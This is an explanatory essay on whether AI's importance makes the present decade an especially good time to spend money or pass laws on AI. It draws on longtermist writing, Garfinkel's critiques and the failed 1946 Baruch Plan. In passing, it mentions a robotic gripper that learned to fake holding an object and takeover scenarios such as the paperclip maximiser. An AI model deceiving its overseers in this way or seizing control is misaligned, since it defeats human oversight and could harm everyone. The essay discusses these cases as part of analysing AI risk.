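# Does AI's importance make the present a pivotal time to act?

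## Two claims about AI, one about importance and one about timing

Many researchers, philosophers, grantmakers and legislators believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world a great deal. Many of them also believe that the next few years are an unusually good time to spend money on AI, work on it or pass laws about it. Philosophers know the second claim from debates over whether we live at the "hinge of history", Derek Parfit's phrase for the most decisive period of human history. Donors consider it when they choose between giving now and giving later.

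Suppose a charitable foundation has $50 million for work on AI, and two of its directors, Maria and David, expect AI to change work, government and war as deeply as steam and factories did. Maria wants to spend the money within three years on AI safety research and a campaign for a law in the current session of parliament. David wants to put most of it into an endowment, fund some research into which measures would help, and back a law once it is clearer what the law should require.

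Maria and David don't contradict each other about how much AI matters. David could expect larger effects than Maria does and want to save for that reason. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) describes a fund that holds its money until a good chance to shape the long-term future comes up, and gives the period before advanced AI comes into wide use as an example. The two directors disagree about how much a dollar buys this year compared with 2040, when it would have earned interest and could be spent with better knowledge.

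### The two claims

The importance claim is that AI will have very large effects on the world, whenever they come. The pivotal-present claim is that money or work spent on AI in the next ten years or so does much more good than the same amount spent later.

The importance claim describes a technology and its consequences. It doesn't specify a date, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can do anything about AI. The pivotal-present claim compares two uses of the same resource, so its truth depends on what people can do, how much they know, and how much others are already spending, none of which is part of the importance claim.

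Each claim can be true without the other. AI might transform the world in 2090, or it might do so in 2032 by a process that no donor or parliament could influence. In both cases AI would be important, but the present would offer no special opportunity to act. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) makes the same point about human extinction. Knowing that the risk was high would not help anyone decide what to do if we could do nothing to reduce it. Timing can also matter for something much less important, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone 2019) uses as an example of a technology that has become very hard to change. Its inventor patented the layout in 1878, and it is still in use although many people now think it a poor one. An hour of effort on a better layout in the 1870s would presumably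 have achieved far more than an hour today.

### Three strengths of the importance claim

People who agree that AI is "a big deal" may mean quite different things. The weakest version of the importance claim is that AI will have large economic and social effects, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also count deep changes in one area that don't spread through the economy, such as the change nuclear weapons made to warfare. They thought that wider use of the AI that existed when they wrote, for surveillance for example, could be enough to cause such a change.

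A stronger version puts the effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Writers usually express it with the term "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers take this to mean something much smaller, partly because business writers talk so freely of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale Open Philanthropy meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

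Writers can use "transformative" for effects of very different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word alone for effects like those of electricity, and call effects on the level of the industrial revolution "radically transformative". From here on, "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning unless a forecaster gives another.

The strongest version of the importance claim is that what happens when advanced AI arrives will fix, for better or worse, much of what follows for centuries or longer. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, have in mind an AI system that takes control in pursuit of its own goals, or a dictator who uses AI to make his rule permanent. Change on the scale of the industrial revolution need not fix the future in this way, since it can leave later generations free to arrange their affairs differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone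 do include irreversibility in all their levels, but in a weaker sense. Nobody can now undo electricity, but that doesn't mean it put the world on a lastingly good or bad course. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), which covers effects on science, conflict, power, collective reasoning and values, leaves open how large and lasting AI's impacts will be, and whether they will be good or bad.

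None of these definitions includes a date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that many people thought the radical kind of AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible, but this doesn't weaken their definition. Authors who want to conclude that we should hurry have to add a claim about timing. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, adopts Karnofsky's definition and adds that the transition would be much faster than the earlier revolutions. It calls for quicker research, arguing that waiting could leave it too late to soften the harms. That warning may well be right, but it needs its own support.

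### Expected value and longtermism

Nobody knows what AI will do, so both claims are about expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. For a donor or a legislator, the useful quantity is leverage, meaning here the expected good that one extra unit of resources would do in a given place, time or scenario. This is narrower than the total value at stake.

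Longtermism is the view that how good our actions are depends largely on their effects on the far future. Greaves and colleagues treat the far future as starting about a hundred years from now. They argue from a moral premise, that joy and suffering matter equally whenever they occur, and an estimate of how many people are still to come. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion.

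When so many lives are at stake, small changes in probability matter a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying these minimums gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, that reduction saves a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives per $100. Bednets against malaria save about 0.025 lives per $100. The inputs are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

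Even if every figure is correct, the calculation compares AI work with bednets rather than AI work today with AI work in 2040. David could accept it without changing his mind about the endowment.

Longtermism has become tied to the question of timing because many longtermists consider AI the greatest threat to the long-run future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably lasting loss.) But longtermism does not entail that the present is special. MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* treats these as two very different claims, and notes that a longtermist who finds the present unremarkable can invest for people who will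 live at a better time to act.

People who reject longtermism can ask the timing question too. Someone who cares only about people now alive may want to know whether a dollar spent this decade on AI safety, or on helping workers who lose their jobs, helps those people more than a dollar spent next decade. The post *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* recommends making the case to most audiences in these terms, since people can worry that they and everyone they know might die without holding any theory about the far future. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* replies that extinction is the only existential risk that is easy to justify prioritizing without longtermism, because other lasting losses fall mostly on people not yet born. Rejecting longtermism also shortens the period over which waiting makes sense, because a fund that pays out in two centuries does nothing for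 anyone alive today.

### Comparing causes, and comparing years

Cause prioritisation is the business of deciding which problems deserve the next unit of money or work. The usual method rates a problem on three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, defines them so that their product is the quantity we want:

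good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, meaning how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the effort. The third is neglectedness, which is high when few resources already go to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a larger proportional increase. Readers can measure scale by their own values, longtermist or not.

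A problem can be very large and still be a poor use of money. Ageing accounts in some way for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes study its causes. But many scientists think it is very hard to treat, which 80,000 Hours counts as a major reason against working on it now. How neglected a problem is can matter just as much. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument for strong longtermism, and they are unsure whether the view would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

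The importance claim concerns the scale of the problem. Answering the timing question requires calculating the full product of the factors for both the present and a later date, and scale may be the factor that changes least between them. The figures below are invented and hold scale fixed.

| When the money is spent | Yearly spending by others | Share of the problem a doubling would solve | Share that an extra $1 million solves |
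|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2040, after a rush of funding | $10 billion | 10% | 0.001% |
| 2040, with little new funding | $200 million | 10% | 0.05% |

In both futures, people have learned enough that doubling the effort achieves ten times as much as it does today. If many other funders have entered the field, a dollar spent now still does ten times as much good as a dollar spent later. If they have stayed away, a dollar spent later does five times as much good as a dollar spent now.

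Instead of spending now on the problem itself, which we can call direct work, one can invest. MacAskill uses "investment" broadly, to include both putting money into financial assets and spending time increasing the number of people who share one's aims. David's study of which measures would help is also investment, though it costs money today, because it is meant to improve later spending.

The familiar reason to invest is financial returns. MacAskill calculates that a sum earning 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. It grows only 1.6-fold in a decade, so interest is unlikely to determine whether to spend in this decade or the next, but learning could. In MacAskill's example, you have a 60% chance of picking the right use for a unit of resources, while some future person would have an 80% chance. The unit is worth 1 if used correctly and nothing otherwise, so the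 expected value of passing it on is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for using it yourself. MacAskill calls the expected good that a unit of direct spending does at a given time the "influentialness" of that time.

### From importance to a pivotal present

Importance is perhaps necessary for leverage over the long-run future but not sufficient, as Garfinkel argued in the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Getting from the claim that AI is important to the claim that the present is pivotal requires five further conditions.

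1. The outcome could go either way, and we can tell beforehand which way is better.
2. The outcome will last once the world has reached it.
3. The transition, meaning the period in which transformative AI arrives and society adjusts to it, is near.
4. People can do useful work on it now.
5. Nobody will be able to do that work as well later.

The five conditions come in degrees, and someone can be fairly confident of each while doubting that all five hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. Since the pivotal-present claim is about expected good, a 33% chance might be enough to support it if the gain from acting early were large.

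Greaves and MacAskill give a recipe for influencing the far future that comes close to this list. They call a condition of the world a persistent state if the world tends to stay in it for a very long time once it gets there. Greaves and colleagues compare it to the hole on a windy putting green, where the ball stops rolling. The recipe requires two or more such states that differ in value, a world that has not yet entered any of them but might in the foreseeable future, and something we can do now to change the odds. That covers the first four conditions, though "foreseeable" is looser than ten years. The recipe has no counterpart to the fifth, and their argument does not need one, because they aim only to show that we can improve the far future, and they count saving for later as one way to do so. A donor could therefore accept the whole recipe and still save the money, if he or she thought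 a dollar would shift the odds as much in 2040.

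## Why a transformative technology may offer little leverage

The first of the five conditions is that the outcome could go either way and that we can tell beforehand which way is better. People easily take this for granted when a technology is as powerful as AI. Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned it in his 2018 talk to effective altruists in London. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and quite a few of its members were considering a career in AI.

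### The "AI is a big deal" argument

Garfinkel started from an argument he found intuitively appealing. It has three premises.

1. The future matters most, so an action that affects later generations is likely to be more pressing than one that affects only the world today.
2. Technology will probably make the distant future very different from the present, just as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago.
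3. Among the technologies that might bring such large changes, AI stands out.

Garfinkel agreed with much of the argument that working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future. He thought that machines could eventually do everything people do, and that a world with such machines would look very different from ours. He rejected only the last step, which is that working on AI offers leverage because AI would change the world so much. Electricity, steel, the steam engine and the wheel are among the most transformative technologies ever developed, but it is hard to imagine what anyone could have done early on to improve their effects in a lasting and foreseeable way.

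Garfinkel doubted that an Englishman in 1780 who knew that industry was about to transform the world could have done much to make it go well for people living today. In an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), he moved the example to 1750 and suggested that the man might have tried to influence which country led, since industrialising first made England dominant for a time. The man could also have helped new methods spread, or tried to speed up economic growth in the belief that growth is good in the long run. But England's lead had faded a good deal after 200 years, and perhaps not even a large organisation could have changed the institutions that put England first.

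The Englishman may be unable to change the outcome, and may not know which change would be an improvement. Nobody in 1780 knew that burning coal on a large scale would warm the climate. Anyone who had known would still have had to persuade Britain's manufacturers and their foreign competitors not to burn coal.

A simple formula captures both difficulties. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and one is better than the other by an amount D. We favour one of them, and there is a probability q that it really is the better one. A unit of work raises the chance of the outcome we favour by Δ. If we are right, we gain Δ × D in expectation, and if we are wrong we lose the same amount:

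expected gain = q × Δ × D − (1 − q) × Δ × D = (2q − 1) × Δ × D

The technology's importance affects only D. For the Englishman, D was enormous, but Δ was tiny and q was perhaps not much above one half. If q is 0.55, his work is worth a tenth of what it would be if he were certain of the right direction. If q is 0.5, it is worth nothing, however large D is. Uncertainty reduces the value more here than in MacAskill's example of choosing correctly 60% or 80% of the time, because a wrong choice there wasted the resource but did no harm.

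The 1780 example is fairly weak evidence. It depends on our failing to think of something useful the man could have done, and Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. He gave a fuller explanation for the Neolithic revolution, the shift from hunting and gathering to farming, in a 2020 discussion thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Groups at the time had little ability to coerce one another or make binding promises. If farming gave one group an edge, the others had to take it up or lose influence. Farming therefore spread almost inevitably, although some evidence suggests that people often preferred the older way of life. Customs and institutions also drifted over the generations, especially before writing, so a group that had found a better way to organise a farming society could not have expected it to last. This explanation gives us a reason to think Δ was close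 to zero that doesn't depend on our own lack of ideas.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

In his talk, Garfinkel then considered three more specific reasons to work on AI. Each describes a way the long-run outcome might depend on what people do.

One risk is that AI could cause instability that leads to a permanently damaging war or collapse. Countries will compete for AI's economic and military benefits, some will gain power at the expense of others, and new weapons may make attack easier or accidental escalation more likely. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel gave the example of underwater drones that track nuclear submarines. A country is less able to deter an attack if it can't rely on its submarines surviving one.

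He thought we shouldn't assume that AI would be destabilising at all, because hardly anyone had studied these risks. He also pointed out that longtermists have to set a high bar, because a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might have no large effect on the far future. And someone who mainly wants to prevent war between great powers has other options. He told Lempel and colleagues that he wasn't sure hypersonic missiles would be less destabilising than AI over the next couple of decades. He added that work on US-China relations might do more good than work on either.

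One argument for acting now is that decisions about how to design or govern AI might be locked in for centuries, as parts of the US Constitution have been. Garfinkel replied that history contains few examples of very long lock-in, and even fewer where people could have predicted which decisions would be good. Some major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but ancient Egypt was a dominant power for about as long and its culture has little influence today. AI might make institutions more durable than any in history, but in 2018 Garfinkel thought that truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon.

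The argument from accidents is that advanced AI systems might derail civilisation by doing something their designers never intended. The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their standard illustration, a factory owner tells an extremely capable system to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to do so.

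Garfinkel complained that little had been published on such accidents, and that most of it dated from before the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The story also requires a single system to leap far ahead of every other, which he saw no clear reason to expect. In the story, designers give a goal to a system that is already very capable, whereas in machine learning a system tends to acquire its goals and abilities together. The story also depends on human preferences being too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either. One commenter on the talk replied that whether the goal comes before or after the ability doesn't affect the priority of safety work, since a catastrophic accident is possible in both cases.

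Even so, Garfinkel ranked work on AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". He knew of no cause that was highly assured of improving the long-run future, so one with plausible ways of doing so was already unusual. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. The case for working on nuclear war was stronger in one respect, because he could put a rough minimum on the risk. Such a war could plausibly happen within a century, and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He could find no similar minimum for AI, but thought AI was possibly still the most promising area.

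This comparison between causes gives Maria and David a reason to prefer AI to other uses of the foundation's money, but doesn't help them choose between spending it this year and in 2040. The count of a hundred people is also eight years old, and each person who has joined the field since weakens the part of the argument that depends on it.

### Garfinkel's views in 2020

By the time of the interview, Garfinkel had examined the classic accident arguments more closely, and he thought an existential accident was roughly a tenth as likely as he once had. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could affect the long run, but not enough to offset that drop. He compared the published case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, which leaves the theorem unproven but not necessarily false.

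His main reason was that he expected AI to progress gradually, so people would see minor failures and have time to fix them before any system was powerful enough to cause a disaster. He mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. If training often produced this kind of deception, he expected developers to notice many more cases long before a single system could destroy the world. He accepted that this reasoning is weaker the more suddenly AI advances.

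In the thread, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. He thought this was lower than most estimates in the field but more than high enough to justify a lot of work. The bottom of his range matches the figure Greaves and MacAskill use in their comparison with bednets, so a reader could share his doubts about the classic arguments and still accept that figure. The share of the risk that extra money would remove is the uncertain number in the comparison.

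His career advice was similar. He encouraged machine learning researchers who cared about the long run to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. But he would not urge someone already drawn to another good area, such as preventing pandemics, to switch. He gave these opinions in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

### How AI might differ from steam

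Several people replied that comparing AI to steam engines and wheels leaves something out. One commenter on the talk thought the big difference was that an AI accident might kill everyone, which nobody could have said of industry or farming. The commenter could think of only two other risks on that scale, nuclear war and pandemics, and added that people could reduce the danger from AI through safety research and policies that discourage arms races.

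This reply deals well with half of the Englishman's difficulty. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is the worse outcome, so q is close to 1, and extinction is certainly permanent. But the reply doesn't establish how large Δ is. If Garfinkel is right that developers will notice smaller failures and have strong reasons to fix them, an extra researcher adds less, because others would have done much of the work anyway. If the problem is so hard that nobody can solve it, an extra researcher adds nothing. Leverage is greatest between these extremes, where disaster is likely but more work could prevent it.

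Another commenter observed that AI can take many forms. A wheel has to be round, but several quite different kinds of AI system could become very powerful. The costs of switching, market forces and branding might then keep an early design in use even if it wasn't the best. That makes the outcome more open, but designs that survive for such reasons tend to last only for decades. Microsoft Windows, which Garfinkel mentions in the interview, has kept some of its features and security flaws for decades. If a rival design gives its users a large enough advantage, competition will spread it, as it spread farming. Someone who wants to influence the choice also has to know which design will turn out better. The commenter's point therefore supports leverage over the next few decades more than leverage over the far future, though someone who rejects longtermism may be asking only about the next few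 decades.

A questioner at the talk suggested that AI is different in kind because it is a problem-solving machine. Garfinkel thought the best version of this idea was that people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but said that if the handover takes a thousand years, people today probably can't do much to shape it.

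In the thread he also gave two reasons why AI might escape the forces that made farming unstoppable. First, if progress is sudden and concentrated in one place, one political community could become so much stronger than the rest that it no longer has to compete with them. Second, values and institutions might be more stable once machines do most of the work of running society, and a group that controlled the design of those machines could have enormous influence over the long-run future. He agreed with a questioner that the comparison with earlier revolutions becomes weaker the faster AI takes off. But most of that influence would belong to the group in control, and a donor with no access to that group might be in much the same position as the Englishman.

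The essay *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* objects that his argument would count against almost any attempt to influence the far future. It suggests that the size of the possible effects and our uncertainty about their direction mostly cancel out, so it's often still worth acting on a guess. The formula supports this up to a point. With q at 0.51 we keep 2% of the full gain, which is still a lot if the full gain is vast. But if q is really 0.49, the same work does harm in expectation, and a larger D makes that harm greater. So however large D is, we still need some reason, even a weak one, to favour one direction.

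A commenter on the essay calls the case for AI risk disjunctive, meaning that several separate arguments support it, so anyone who studies them in detail will probably find at least one convincing. If three independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being right, there is a 14% chance that at least one is. This is a good reason to take the risk more seriously but a weaker reason to expect much from any one project, because a project that makes accidental nuclear escalation less likely may do nothing about misdirected goals.

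Garfinkel thought that the more gradual AI progress is, the more concerns about political instability and lasting bad outcomes matter compared with concerns about accidents. He also suspected that these political risks were harder to reduce. Enough research might solve a technical safety problem, but some of the political risks might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, which perhaps no amount of research could create.

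### Atomic energy in 1945 and 1946

Governments have seriously discussed an institution of that kind. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the early attempts to control atomic energy for lessons about technologies such as AI. People at the time knew the technology mattered. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in any future major war. In 1944, before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race, and by the end of 1945 scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control.

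In early 1946 a US government committee asked consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer to draw up a plan for international control of atomic energy. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that a United Nations agency own and run all the mines, refineries and plants that produced material for bombs, and that the United States hand over its weapons and facilities in stages. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

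President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it to rule out a Security Council veto on atomic matters, punish violators swiftly, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. He introduced his plan in June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later, on 19 June, Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban under which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

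Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. Any agreement had to proceed in stages, and the order favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to disclose its research and materials before the Americans gave anything up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Historians believe that Stalin, who had committed himself to building a bomb, was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected their monopoly to last for years.

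American policymaking was also muddled. Truman had picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have been enough. They look for success only in scenarios much further from what happened, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, far less conflict between the two countries, or leaders with much more foresight. Stalin's death would have been luck. It might have changed the outcome in 1946, but the first condition requires an outcome that people could have changed by working on it.

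For the campaigners of 1946, D in the formula was huge and q seemed high, but Δ was very small. They thought they knew which way to push, but they could not change the outcome. The Englishman would not have known which way to push.

They also knew less about the direction than they believed. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have supplied countries with "denatured" power-plant fuel that its authors thought nobody could use in weapons, but such fuel is technically impossible to make. A successful campaign might therefore have spread dangerous material around the world labeled as safe fuel. Knowing whether this plan would prevent an arms race was much harder than seeing that a world without one would be better.

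People in power also saw the moment differently. Most American policymakers were looking no more than about a decade ahead and weren't very worried about an arms race. By the middle of 1946, when Baruch was speaking of the quick and the dead, his own government had given up any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI have interpreted this history, cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American advantage.

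We shouldn't rest too much on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against using the outcome as the main evidence, since one large shock could have changed it, and historians know much less about the Soviet side. The failure also doesn't prove that the attempt was a mistake, because nobody in 1945 could be certain that Stalin would refuse, and even a small chance of avoiding the arms race might have justified the effort.

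International control looks even harder for AI than for atomic energy, because private companies lead AI's development, much of the knowledge is public, and countries would have more trouble verifying what a rival is doing. But a researcher who finds a way to prevent accidents can publish it without a rival government's consent. The Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence about treaties between great powers than about technical safety work.

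There were still chances to act on nuclear weapons after the summer of 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one Baruch wanted, which from 1957 carried out partial measures against the spread of the bomb. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic arms in Moscow in 1972, the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* said that the future of the world might well depend on the next round of talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, says those negotiations prepared the way for later treaties that reduced arsenals further. A donor who had saved money in 1946 might have found better uses for it by the 1970s, provided there was no nuclear war in the meantime.

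## What it means for a period to be pivotal

Baruch presented one summer as a moment of final choice, and Derek Parfit made a similar claim about centuries. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries "the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live during the hinge of history, and that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". At the Oxford Union in 2015 he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the universe, we may be living in the most critical part of its history, because only we can start a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and we could still ruin that chance.

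Parfit's books assert that the present is pivotal but, as MacAskill points out, don't argue for it. Words like "important" and "critical" are also vague. "Important" might refer to how much changes in a period, while "dangerous" suggests a high probability of disaster, and "decisive" suggests that the result will settle what happens afterwards. A period can be dangerous without being decisive, as when nobody can prevent a war but the survivors rebuild much the same society.

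Parfit's period, "the next few centuries", is also long. Someone who fully agreed with him could save money until 2200 and still spend it within that period. MacAskill therefore examines a stronger claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If the best time to act is after our deaths, we have a reason to save, whether that time comes in a hundred years or a thousand.

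*Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the hinge as a time when humanity has disproportionate influence over the long-term future. This is clearer than Parfit about what to measure, but it concerns the influence of humanity as a whole. That influence could peak in a year when a donor's money, perhaps a few million dollars, would change nothing.

### Influentialness

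In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of direct spending does then. To compare two times, he imagines that you can give one unit of resources to a longtermist living at either time, who must spend it on direct work. The time you would choose is the more influential one. Since money is hard to compare across centuries, he uses a megajoule of usable energy as the unit, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

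By this measure, a quiet century can be more pivotal than an eventful one. According to the post, the twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth. But only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have had more direct effect then.

Influentialness also includes the good that people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will do and has a chance to talk him out of entering politics, but doesn't take it. That person was highly influential, even though they didn't change history.

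What people know matters too. Suppose a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill would call her time pivotal but not influential, because she couldn't have turned resources into much expected value. The pivotal-present claim, despite its name, is closer to a claim that the present is influential in his sense. If we face a great opportunity this decade but can't recognise it, money spent now does no more good than it would at any other time.

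Better knowledge can therefore make a later time more influential even if its opportunities are worse. In MacAskill's figures, you have a 60% chance of choosing well and a future person has an 80% chance, so you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass your resources on. If fees and theft took a quarter of the money on the way, the future person's expected result would be 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, the same as if you spent the money yourself.

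The opportunities can change as well. Suppose your best option today is worth 1 unit. If a future person has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth only 0.5, passing your resources on to them has an expected value of 1.25, which is better than using them now. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and using them now is better. These probabilities are our own, because we are the ones deciding. MacAskill admits that thinking of future people as machines for converting resources into good outcomes is a little cold-hearted, but he finds it useful here.

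He leaves investment out of the measure because earlier generations would otherwise have a built-in advantage. Whenever a later generation could do more good with a dollar, the earlier one could invest it and pass it on with interest.

He also applies the measure to a particular person at a particular time, since two people alive in the same year can have very different options. Even if this is the best moment in history to protect the long-run future, a farmer in the rural Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities to do so. In 1946 Stalin could have changed the outcome of the atomic talks, but a scientist campaigning in Chicago almost certainly could not have. The next ten years might be pivotal for the head of an AI company but ordinary for a foundation with $50 million.

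One ambiguity affects the numbers. MacAskill connects influentialness to an economic model of giving by Philip Trammell, in which the good done at a time depends on how much altruists spend, how quickly the returns diminish, and a scale factor that reflects the opportunities available. Influentialness is the scale factor. Using a square root to represent diminishing returns, which is only one possible choice, we can write:

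good done = s × √x

Here x is total spending and s is the scale factor. The good done by one more dollar is s ÷ (2√x), which depends on how much others are spending as well as on s. Suppose s is 1 today and altruists spend $100 million, while in 2040 s is 3 and they spend $10 billion. Although the scale factor triples, an extra dollar in 2040 does only 30% as much good as one today.

A commenter on the 2019 post noticed the problem. If people in some century built an AI system that protected good values forever, and so many people wanted to help that every useful project had enough money, it would seem odd to call that century uninfluential. Yet an extra dollar would achieve almost nothing. Donors need to know how much an extra dollar would achieve, which is what leverage means here. They can learn this from the post's choice between two recipients, but not from the scale factor alone.

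### Four meanings of "pivotal"

In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave a very large asteroid as the simplest example of how human history might end. A hypothetical asteroid can also help distinguish four things people might mean when they call a period pivotal.

Suppose astronomers announce this year that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2500 and kill everyone unless somebody pushes it off course. Nobody can yet build a suitable engine. By 2150 engineers can, but an impact 350 years away attracts hardly any money. In 2180 the asteroid passes close to the Earth. A gentle push before then would make it miss in 2500, but afterwards only a far larger engine will work. Governments begin to worry in 2300 and spend trillions. After 2480 no launch can arrive in time.

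| Years | Can people still change the outcome? | Spending by others | Percentage points that an extra $1 million adds to the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2150 | Yes | Very little | 0.0001 |
| 2150–2180 | Yes, with a gentle push | Very little | 0.01 |
| 2180–2300 | Yes, with a larger engine | Very little | 0.0001 |
| 2300–2480 | Yes, with a larger engine | Trillions of dollars | 0.000001 |
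| 2480–2500 | No | Nothing that helps | 0 |

If a pivotal period is one in which a great deal happens, the pivotal year is 2500, assuming nobody has moved the asteroid, though by then it is too late to do anything. If it is one in which the outcome is open, it runs from now until 2480. That is more than 450 years, and an open outcome is no reason to prefer one decade of it to another. If it is the period in which an extra unit of effort does the most good, it is the thirty years before the asteroid's close pass. If it is a period after which an option disappears, there are two, one ending in 2180 and one in 2480.

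How much losing an option matters depends on which options remain. If the larger engine turns out to be cheap, missing the chance of a gentle push does little harm. A deadline is also only the date by which people must finish, and they may need to start long before then. The close pass in 2180 is no reason to hurry in 2026 unless the engine takes 150 years to develop.

High risk and high leverage don't have to coincide either. Another commenter on the post also used asteroids to make this point. Before the twentieth century people could do nothing about them, and once humanity has mature colonies in space, no single impact could kill everyone. In between, people can track asteroids, try to redirect them and work to establish colonies sooner. That makes the period critical even if the risk is unusually low throughout.

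Neither fast progress in AI nor expert disagreement about how the transition will turn out shows what a foundation's next million dollars would change. Fast progress shows that a lot is happening. The disagreement may mean that the outcome is open, or that something has already settled it and nobody knows which way.

### Which other times to compare with

To call a period the most influential, we have to say which periods we are comparing it with. In MacAskill's main version of the claim, we are among the very most influential people (for example, in the top million) out of the astronomical number who will ever live. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this wording assumes humanity will survive for a very long time, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill also considers a restricted version, which compares us only with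 people who will live in the next thousand years.

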